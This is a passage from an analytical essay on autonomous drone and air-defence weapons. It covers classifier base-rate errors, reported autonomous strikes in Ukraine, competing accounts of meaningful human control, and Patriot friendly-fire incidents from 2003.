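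A drone can avoid jamming more directly by unspooling a fibre-optic cable behind it. Video and commands travel through the glass as light, which a radio jammer can't affect. Carey, who argues that human approval of each strike has become unworkable in Ukraine, accepts that these drones are an exception. Where a cable reaches, jamming is no reason to hand target selection to software. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to the length of the spool, so it is no help for strikes hundreds of kilometres away.

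It also still requires a pilot for every drone. The Cipher Brief essay reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, during a campaign by the Russian drone unit Rubicon, and that front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Ukraine wants its pilots to be able to work from anywhere in the country in the near term, and ultimately wants full autonomy. An army this short of pilots would probably keep moving towards autonomy even if nobody jammed its drones.

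### How a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose a searching drone carries a classifier that finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. These figures are invented. The drone searches a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The classifier flags 19 of the military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so only about 49 per cent of its flags are right. If the drone dives on the first vehicle it flags, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

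Now move the drone to a stretch of front where half of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The same software flags 475 of the 500 military vehicles and 10 of the 500 civilian ones, so about 98 per cent of its flags are right. In general:

share of flags that are right = (d × m) / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

Here d is the share of military vehicles that the classifier finds, f is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, and m, the base rate, is the share of all vehicles that are military. A manufacturer can estimate d and f on a test range, but m depends on where and when the crew uses the drone.

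Better detection would barely help in the district. Even if the software found all 20 military vehicles, only about half of the vehicles it flagged would be military. At the front, 98 per cent of the current software's flags are correct. To match that in the district, it would have to cut its false flags from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 2,450.

A second check can also help if it is independent of the first. If the drone attacked only when two independent classifiers agreed, and each had the error rates above, the share of correct flags in the district would rise from 49 to 98 per cent. Drones of the same model, even in a swarm of ten, don't provide independent checks, because they run the same software and a van that resembles a military truck on one camera will probably resemble one on another.

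The same arithmetic applies to air defence. Over the air base at night, there might be twenty hostile drones and one friendly helicopter. With these error rates, about 99.9 per cent of the objects a classifier flagged as hostile would be hostile, because there is almost nothing else to flag. Beside a busy city, the sensors might also pick up 980 birds, hobby drones, police drones and airliners over an evening, and the figure would fall to about 49 per cent, the same as in the district full of vans. An attacker can also benefit from an uncluttered setting, such as a patch of sea that holds only warships. But an attacker can rarely clear an enemy's roads the way a defender can often order friendly aircraft out of the sky above a base.

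The helicopter has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, as does each delivery van, however many hostile drones are nearby. The few friendly or civilian objects in the area can therefore be at serious risk even when most flags are correct.

Carey's main proposal would in effect manage the base rate. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate each one for the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and limit autonomy there for a fixed period. The crew would load these limits before launch, so the drone would not need a radio link to drop to its most restrictive mode when it crossed a boundary or its time ran out. Jamming would make its position estimate drift, so Carey would bar autonomous operation in cells where the drone could not locate itself precisely enough. The ratings also depend on good intelligence, and civilians can walk into a cell after a commander has rated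 it empty.

In Ukraine, much of the target recognition happens well before a drone attacks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, describes software that analyses drone footage, tracks targets and guides the last stretch of a flight, but typically does not find, select and engage targets by itself. According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own frontline footage. Avengers, a tool in the Delta battlefield software, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week from drone and camera feeds, The Cipher Brief reports. It can't fire a weapon, and people validate the targets and decide which ones are worth a munition.

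At its peak, that is one detection every 50 seconds, day and night. If Avengers had the error rates of the imagined classifier and watched the district where 20 in 1,000 vehicles are military, about 6,000 of those weekly detections would be civilian vehicles. The proportion of civilian vehicles is probably far lower over the front line. An analyst who checks a detection can supply the independent second look, because they may know that a farmer owns the truck or that the enemy unit left yesterday, but a tired analyst who approves everything doesn't supply it.

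### Evidence from combat

Weapons that search for their own targets predate current AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, can circle for more than two hours until it detects a radar of a type on its list, then dives on it. In *Army of None*, Scharre classes it as fully autonomous because the person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so a matching signal is likely to come from a military one, but the Harpy can't distinguish a radar in a field from one on a school roof. Several countries have bought it, but there is little public evidence of its use in combat. The better-documented strikes, including Azerbaijan's in 2016 and 2020, involved the Harop, a later model that an operator can direct through a camera.

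The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, became famous in 2021 because of a few sentences in a report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that such weapons had hunted retreating forces in 2020 and could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not show that any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it struck, and the manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to choose the target. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom points out that nobody confirmed any deaths.

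In a claim made public in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had once sent ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode" to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Glavcom, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could watch the video or call them off. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

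The claim rests on one man's account. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in it, and he was not at the test, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The date is also uncertain. Mako puts the test in about mid-2024, while other accounts place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. However, Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, and it would be odd to invent something there that the defence ministry forbids. If the test did happen, the later flights could show only the damage, not what else the drones had detected or whether the soldiers were trying to surrender.

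Russia's V2U has left more physical evidence. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence agency described the drone's key feature as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the agency found a laser sensor that points at the ground, and suggested that the drone can compare camera footage with images on a 128-gigabyte drive. These parts are good evidence that the V2U can navigate without a pilot but weaker evidence that it selects targets, because a drone with the same parts could be flying to one building that an operator had picked from a photograph.

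Sources also disagree about whether an operator can control the V2U. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that a pilot can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar's April 2026 report for CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis that found no components for operator control in intercepted V2Us. Russia may have removed the control link from some versions. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, based on the missing components and the drones' behaviour in combat, including groups that seem to coordinate by visual markings.

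The most detailed evidence comes from an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation in August. According to Meduza, Ukrainian experts and officials told the paper that the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software then chose the aim point, apparently a propane tank.

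The drone never reached the tank. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was a flying error, and the software may have recognised its target correctly. Even a classifier with no false positives would not have prevented the crash. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up in time, but people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

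The published accounts don't establish whether this was an autonomous strike in the strict sense. If the drone could attack only the propane tanks at the station its operators had picked, it was arguably semi-autonomous, like a weapon sent against one particular formation of battle tanks. If it would have attacked any propane tank it passed on the way, it was autonomous.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in portraying Russia as reckless. Some of it has outside support, since reporters photographed minicomputers in two other recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relied on the Times for their coverage, so they don't corroborate it. Bondar told the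 Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her April report had said that Russia kept using its autonomous system despite civilian casualties, so she may have meant that the earlier cases were less well documented.

People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. Error rates measured on a test range may not hold once the other side tries to fool the classifier. A drone that can't recognise the tank may fly on and crash, or it may target something else that looks similar.

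Bondar and Mande's judgement that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy seems to conflict with much of this evidence because they set a demanding standard. They mean a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The Harpy can't do all of that, and the operators in Zaporizhzhia picked the destination themselves. The American directive requires much less, and the Harpy has met its definition for decades. On the evidence so far, states have long had autonomous strike weapons for narrow classes of target, and Russia is probably testing broader ones on the battlefield. No one has publicly shown a drone that can carry out a whole attack from a general instruction.

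Ukraine's official policy is stricter than some of its tests. According to Glavcom, the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and wants a person to identify and confirm the target, but officials are discussing a looser rule with defence companies. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose regiment had no part in the ten-drone test, said that his unit always keeps an operator in control. Yet Fedorov, by then no longer defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that there had been no reports of deaths from those attacks. A fuel depot, at least, does not move, so a person can check its surroundings before launch.

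## What meaningful human control requires in each role

A person who studies a fuel depot, checks who lives nearby and then launches a drone at it has arguably controlled the attack, even if nobody watches the drone arrive, but someone who sends the same drone to look for trucks in a town has decided much less about the attack. Theorists of meaningful human control disagree about where between these two cases a person no longer has enough control. Few of them mention defence or attack in their definitions, so any difference in what the two roles require has to come mostly from the facts of each case.

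### Information, timing and the single attack

Article 36 (2016), the British group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", starts from two premises. The first is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't control the weapon in any serious sense. "Meaningful" signals only that more is needed than pressing the button. The group accepts that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

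Its answer has four elements. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. They need accurate information about the result they want, the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, and where it will operate. Someone has to make a timely judgement and act on it, with some ability to intervene later. Finally, the commander has to be accountable, along with the people who built the weapon and those who supplied the information.

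These elements apply to each individual attack. An attack can include several shots at several objects, but it needs limits in space and time. Without them, a general could approve a whole offensive once and leave the rest to machines. Article 36 therefore holds that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper for treaty delegates, Roff and Moyes add that this judgement has to be made at the tactical level, so an order from a distant headquarters doesn't amount to control over an individual attack.

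In the law of armed conflict, "attack" covers violence in defence as well as offence, so this rule also applies to the air base. A raid of twenty drones is plausibly one attack, and the officer who sets the guns to automatic as it approaches has made a judgement about it. If the officer leaves the guns on automatic and different aircraft appear three hours later, that judgement does not cover firing at them. However, Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined in practical terms how long an attack can last or how far apart its targets can be.

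Area and duration matter because people and objects move in and out of the area and the commander's aims may change. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less controlled. But a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small part of a town.

A rough calculation shows how much limits on area and time can matter. Suppose the base's gun reaches 2 kilometres and runs on automatic for ten minutes, while a strike drone searches a square 10 kilometres on each side for an hour. The gun covers about 12.6 square kilometres for a sixth of an hour, or 2.1 square-kilometre-hours, and the drone covers 100. If unexpected people and vehicles turned up at the same rate everywhere, about 48 times as many would enter the drone's area during its search as would enter the gun's area while it was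 on automatic. The real gap would be wider, since they turn up far more often in streets than in closed airspace. But a strike drone that searched one square kilometre for two minutes would encounter far fewer of them than the gun at the same rate, so the gun's advantage in the first case comes from its tighter limits rather than from being defensive.

### Whether control requires a power to abort

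In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reject this standard because hardly any weapon has ever met it. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and a stone can't be called back once it is thrown. They argue that we can't identify what is new about autonomy with a definition that most past warfare would fail.

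One proposal divides meaningful human control into three components. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers must have done enough for the operators to control the weapon effectively. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on can't meet this standard, but a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors.

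The comparison with a stone is weaker for drones that search, because they may fly for an hour, and much more can change in that time than in the few seconds a stone is in the air. Article 36 makes roughly this point when it suggests that weapons operating for longer may need some capacity for intervention, because the commander's information goes out of date. It therefore doesn't obviously disagree with Horowitz and Scharre about shells or short-range missiles. They may not differ much over long searches either, because a commander who can't call the drone back may soon lack the "sufficient information" that Horowitz and Scharre require.

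Testing definitions against weapons that states already accept has a bigger problem. Armed forces have used supervised defensive guns for decades with little objection, which is good evidence that states tolerate the guns but weaker evidence that the crews control them. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape the standard. If a weapon works too fast for people to intervene, they would allow another system or process to do so in time. An automatic cut-out that stopped a defensive gun when a friendly transponder replied might qualify, as might a boundary that made a strike drone turn back.

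People also disagree about the purpose of requiring human control. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some see it as a way to make sure that people can follow existing law, while others want a separate rule that a weapon could break even if every use of it were otherwise lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on hostilities better than people do, so a more accurate classifier would not answer their objection. The objection is serious for a drone that hunts soldiers, but it seems weaker for a gun that shoots at uncrewed aircraft.

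### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on "guidance control", a theory from the philosophy of free will that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for what they do. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises the theory in two conditions: the person acts through a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, and the mechanism is the person's own. For example, a soldier who would lower a rifle on seeing a child has this kind of control, unlike a sleepwalker holding the same rifle.

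With an autonomous weapon, part of the mechanism is a machine, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the theory into two design requirements. "Tracking" means that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means that its results must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) adds in its summary that this person must have understood what the system could do.

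The commander of the air base wants to destroy drones and spare helicopters. The guns track those reasons if they hold fire when a helicopter appears. The commander of the strike drone wants to destroy military trucks, but also has reason to spare a driver who has climbed out with his hands up, or a truck parked beside an ambulance. A classifier that recognises the shape of a truck doesn't respond to the surrender or the ambulance. A simple gun can therefore track its commander's reasons where much more sophisticated software fails to, because there are fewer reasons to track.

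Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that someone can be in the loop and still lack the information, mental capacity or understanding of the machine that control requires. For example, a pilot approving targets from a blurred picture may be no better than the software at noticing a surrender.

The tracing condition seems too easy to satisfy if any one person is enough. It would be odd to say that an engineer who understood the drone's software but knew nothing about the town was in control of an attack there. The two conditions are necessary, but a weapon that meets both may still lack meaningful human control.

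### Control spread across many people

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, by Merel Ekelhof, examines meaningful human control in military practice and concludes that the term is not the only or best way to describe what people do. On Nayak and colleagues' reading, Ekelhof shows that armed forces distribute control across the targeting process rather than concentrating it at the trigger. A pilot bombing a fixed target may rely on lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose and approved the target days earlier. None of them knows everything about the attack, but each can answer for their part in it.

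At the air base, this makes the officer with the stop button less important than the people who closed the airspace, wrote the rules for the guns and trained the crew. In the town, much of the control would lie with the analysts who judged that the trucks were there and the staff who chose the drone's search area.

This is a good description of how air forces work, but it doesn't follow that planning is always enough. The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop" in which decisions at the planning stage can satisfy the requirement. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini accept that this may work for targets planners have already located, such as the fuel depot. They object when a weapon finds targets along the way, because the planners have never assessed those targets or their surroundings.

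### Strict control by default, with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard that suits every weapon. They start from three things that human control is supposed to achieve. A person should stop a malfunctioning weapon from causing unlawful harm to civilians. A person should be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. And decisions about people's lives, bodies and property should come from a moral agent, which a machine isn't. They then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels of control:

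- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: software selects a target, but a person has to approve it before the attack.
- L4: software selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can override it or abort.
- L5: software selects targets and attacks according to goals that people set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

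The default is L1 or L2, so a person has to choose the target. States could agree on exceptions through "bridge rules", which specify what a weapon may do, where, and how it works. These rules would take into account whether the mission is defensive, whether the target contains people, and whether civilians or friendly forces are present. Features such as loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would count in favour of stricter control.

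Supervised fire (L4) might be acceptable only for weapons used exclusively to defend against objects. The sample rule also requires sufficiently structured surroundings. The guns at the air base meet these conditions well, provided they can't fire at crewed aircraft. Individual approval (L3) could be enough for targets that planners have already chosen, since the operator then only needs to confirm that nothing important has changed. It could also be enough against people in places without civilians, such as parts of deserts and the high seas, because the person giving approval can still check whether someone is surrendering or wounded.

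Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the permitted area and time are so narrow that the targeting decisions clearly trace back to a person. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at one specific line of tanks, and count it as L1 even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are much more doubtful about a missile that searches an area marked on a map. They report that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for changes to its Brimstone missile because the autonomous version didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The modified missile let a person pick the target with a laser.

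This scheme would affect attackers more than defenders, but attackers could still use ordinary terminal guidance, because a pilot who locks a drone onto a truck before losing the link is using L1. A drone that lost its link before anyone had found a target would have to abort its mission.

The reason for limiting L4 to defenders is much less clear. Limiting it to uncrewed targets largely addresses the concern about machines deciding to kill people. Limiting it to structured surroundings makes mistakes less likely and easier to foresee, which helps with civilian protection and responsibility. Also requiring the weapon to be defending has no obvious further benefit. A supervised drone attacking uncrewed radars on an uninhabited island could meet all three aims about as well as the base's guns do, yet the L4 exception would exclude it because it is attacking. The International Committee of the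 Red Cross proposed a different rule in 2021. As Amoroso and Tamburrini read it, the proposal would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people but allow those aimed at objects to operate under supervision, in attack or defence.

The restriction probably reflects the weapons that the two authors wanted to keep legal, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. There is also a reasonable practical argument for it. Defenders facing a raid often can't wait, while attackers usually can, so a cautious rule can exclude attackers with fairly little military disadvantage. But this argument depends on urgency, and some defensive shots aren't urgent.

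The levels are also a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Someone who approves twenty tracks in 15 seconds is formally using L3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore ask for displays that show what the software is about to do and why, and for training in its limits. They also warn that people trust software too much when their only job is to veto it, as it is in L4.

### The gun and the searching drone compared

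The table shows how the main tests apply to the air-base gun and to a strike drone that has lost its link over a town, using the areas and times assumed earlier.

| Test | Gun at the air base | Strike drone searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Uncrewed drones | Military trucks, probably with drivers |
| Civilians present | None expected in the closed airspace, perhaps some below it | Many, and they move around |
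| Area | About 12.6 square kilometres | 100 square kilometres |
| Duration | Ten minutes | One hour |
| Time to decide | Possibly hours to set the rules, then seconds for each drone | Possibly hours before launch, then none once the link fails |
| Power to abort | The officer can stop the gun but not recall its rounds | None |
| Cost of a wrong shot | A friendly aircrew, or people hit by rounds and wreckage | A van driver and people nearby |
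| Cost of not firing | A drone may hit the base within a minute or so | The truck gets away, though the crew may find it again |

The gun does better in nearly every row, but several rows would change if the gun were in a city and the drone were searching a closed area of sea.

The last row is most closely connected with defence, because a defender doesn't choose when the raid comes, but even this row has exceptions. If the truck carries a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, letting it go could lead to more deaths than letting one drone through to an empty runway.

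Great danger in not firing also doesn't give the officer more control, because it adds no information, time or power to stop a mistake. It may be a good reason to accept less control, and supporters of automatic air defence would have a stronger argument if they said so. Calling the guns fully controlled hides the fact that some control is being given up for protection.

### Cases that mix defence and attack

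Suppose a treaty let defensive weapons fire under supervision but required a person to approve each target for weapons used in attack. An interceptor crew with no aerial targets left could send its drone at a lorry. If the treaty classified the drone by its design, the crew could use the looser rule for an ordinary ground attack. If it classified each use, a person would have to approve the lorry as a target, but the drone's software would not enforce that rule unless someone had built in a limit. A minimum height for automatic engagements would help, but it would also prevent the drone from automatically engaging Shaheds that fly very low. Amoroso and Tamburrini's word "exclusively" is useful because an interceptor that can pick out lorries by itself doesn't have an exclusively defensive function.

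Weapons that home on radars are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. When a missile battery's radar locks onto an aircraft, the pilot may fire at the radar to survive, which is defence to the pilot but an attack to the battery's crew. The pilot's missile may arrive within a minute or so. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast such short uses with the Harpy NG, a later version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, which can search for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The two cases differ much more clearly in the length of the search and the state of the surroundings than in who is defending.

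The role-based rule works worst for an automatic counterstrike, in which a base traces an incoming drone's radio signal and sends a strike drone to kill the crew that launched it. The purpose is defensive, because killing the crew prevents it from launching more drones. But the targets are people, perhaps in a block of flats, and the signal may come from an aerial some distance from them. The counterstrike is also less urgent, because it doesn't stop the drone already in the air, which the base still has to shoot down.

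Roff and Moyes' rule handles this case well. Shooting down the drone and killing its crew are plausibly separate attacks, so the system needs a new human judgement before moving from the first to the second. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme also excludes supervised fire here, because the weapon targets people. A role-based rule could reach the same result by limiting its exception to uncrewed targets in the air, but it is then hard to say what the word "defensive" adds to the rule.

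### Command in place of control

Some recent writers want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, prefers "mindful human control", which emphasises the human mind, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* proposes "embedded human judgment". The American directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment".

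In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes a person micromanaging machines that have little autonomy. They expect people to move from controlling machines to commanding them as the machines become more capable. In the Australian doctrine they use, command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders.

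Their model is mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and trusted subordinates work out how to achieve that result. At the air base, the order might be to protect the runway until dawn without endangering crewed aircraft. For a group of strike drones, it might be to stop trucks from reaching a bridge. The second order leaves the disputed decision, which vehicles to hit, to the drones.

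Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A deeper weakness of the analogy is that a lieutenant can ask what a vague order means, refuse it if it is unlawful, and be tried afterwards, while a drone cannot do these things in the same sense. Article 36 had already warned against treating machines as legal agents, since only people can apply the law. The charge of micromanagement also seems overstated, because Article 36 asks for human judgement over each attack, which can include several shots, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly want to combine high autonomy with human control.

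### Choosing the program and the map beforehand

Michael Carey argues in a post for the Lieber Institute that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often just formally approving the machine's judgement. He would attach responsibility to two earlier decisions by the commander, choosing a program and marking a map.

A program specifies which kinds of target the drone may engage, under what rules, and with how much autonomy. A single flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and one program may not suit them all, so Carey pairs the program with his map of cells, each with a rating and a time limit. Engineers would certify how reliably each drone can carry out each program. In an empty cell, a suitably certified drone could attack by itself during a set period. Over a hospital, only a drone with a much higher rating could do so, and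 any other would need direct human control.

Armed forces already use fire zones and no-fire areas with time limits, so the paperwork would be familiar. Each cell would have an expiry time and a named author, so investigators could ask whether that person had rated it properly. Carey would allow software to draft the maps once it became better than people at assessing the ground, as long as people still made the decisions. But if officers approved maps as quickly as operators now approve targets, the problem he set out to solve could return.

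The strongest objection is that civilians may enter a cell after it has been checked. Suppose observers find a cell empty at 6:00. The drone needs twenty minutes to get there, so a commander opens the cell to autonomous attack from 6:20 to 6:30. A family that returns at 6:05 to collect its belongings could be attacked at any point in those ten minutes.

Under Carey's safeguard, permissions expire, and the drone then stays in its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. A jammed drone can't receive one, so in practice it would have to abandon the attack. This is an improvement on a drone that keeps searching for targets until its battery runs out. Expiry limits how long a mistaken permission lasts, but it can't correct one that was already out of date when it began. Shortening the period from ten minutes to two would leave the family in danger for less time, but the commander's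 information would still be at least twenty minutes old when the drone arrived.

The farther a drone has to fly, the more conditions at the target can change after launch. The ten quadcopters reportedly sent to the front near Bakhmut flew for about ten minutes. A conventional Shahed, flying at 250 kilometres an hour, takes two hours to reach a target 500 kilometres away. Frequent checks of the target area help only if someone can send the results to the drone during its flight. Commanders could restrict autonomous attacks to places that civilians rarely enter, such as the most dangerous strip along the front. But soldiers may try to surrender there, and a map that records only civilians and friendly troops won't protect them.

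The scheme suits the air base better because the cell covers only a few kilometres of closed airspace, the permission can end when the raid does, and the incoming drones carry no one who could surrender. If a helicopter strays into the cell, the radar can show it within seconds, and an officer who notices it in time can still stop the guns.

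## How well people supervise automated weapons: accidents and experiments

An officer supervising automatic guns has to notice a stray helicopter and trust their own eyes if the screen contradicts them. Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades, and inquiries have reconstructed several of their worst mistakes in detail. In some cases people accepted what the software told them when it was wrong, and in others they misread instruments that were right.

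### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, detected it. Patriot displays its classifications to operators as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explained. The icon for the Tornado indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

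The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the checks available to the Patriot crew. They sent a coded query to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply because the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the Patriot battery with a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. The board of inquiry thought the missing code made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

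The crew could see little of the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they spoke to headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that software was in charge.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which presumably includes the missile's flight. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the track. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

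The software correctly applied its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had written them to cover models from all over the world, and a descending jet with a transponder that wasn't working fitted them. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the rules of engagement, the training, and flight routes that planners had drawn without considering where the Patriots were. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedure.

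Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars*. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a missile track appeared near Karbala in Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and had forgotten or didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

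The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different explanation, from US Central Command. It said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the centre ordered two launches. Hawley thinks the false missile track came from radar interference, not from the jet, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it turned on its own seeker near the end of its flight.

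The accounts disagree about what the order meant, but in both, people had a chance to reject the track and didn't. Three crews agreed, but if they used similar radars and software, their judgments were not necessarily independent checks. The same applies to agreement among drones of the same model.

### One mistake in 20,500 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance. The encrypted transponder system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked a common picture of the sky. And Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suits defending against a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

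In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and stopped at least eight, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Including the two mistaken shootdowns, the batteries made eleven engagements, of which 18 per cent were wrong. Yet there was only about one mistake per 20,500 flights. Mistakes can be very rare per flight and still make up a large share of engagements, which is the same base-rate problem as in the example of the drone searching a district full of delivery vans.

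It also makes the weakness hard to find in testing. If the true rate were one in 20,500, a trial with 2,000 friendly flights would have only about a 9 per cent chance of producing at least one mistaken engagement. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and if Hawley is right about the F/A-18, only the Tornado was misclassified. But crews who had seen Patriot work for years had little in their experience to make them doubt it.

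The board recommended more operator control, but the Air Force had already imposed a stricter limit. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

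### Cases in which people made the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

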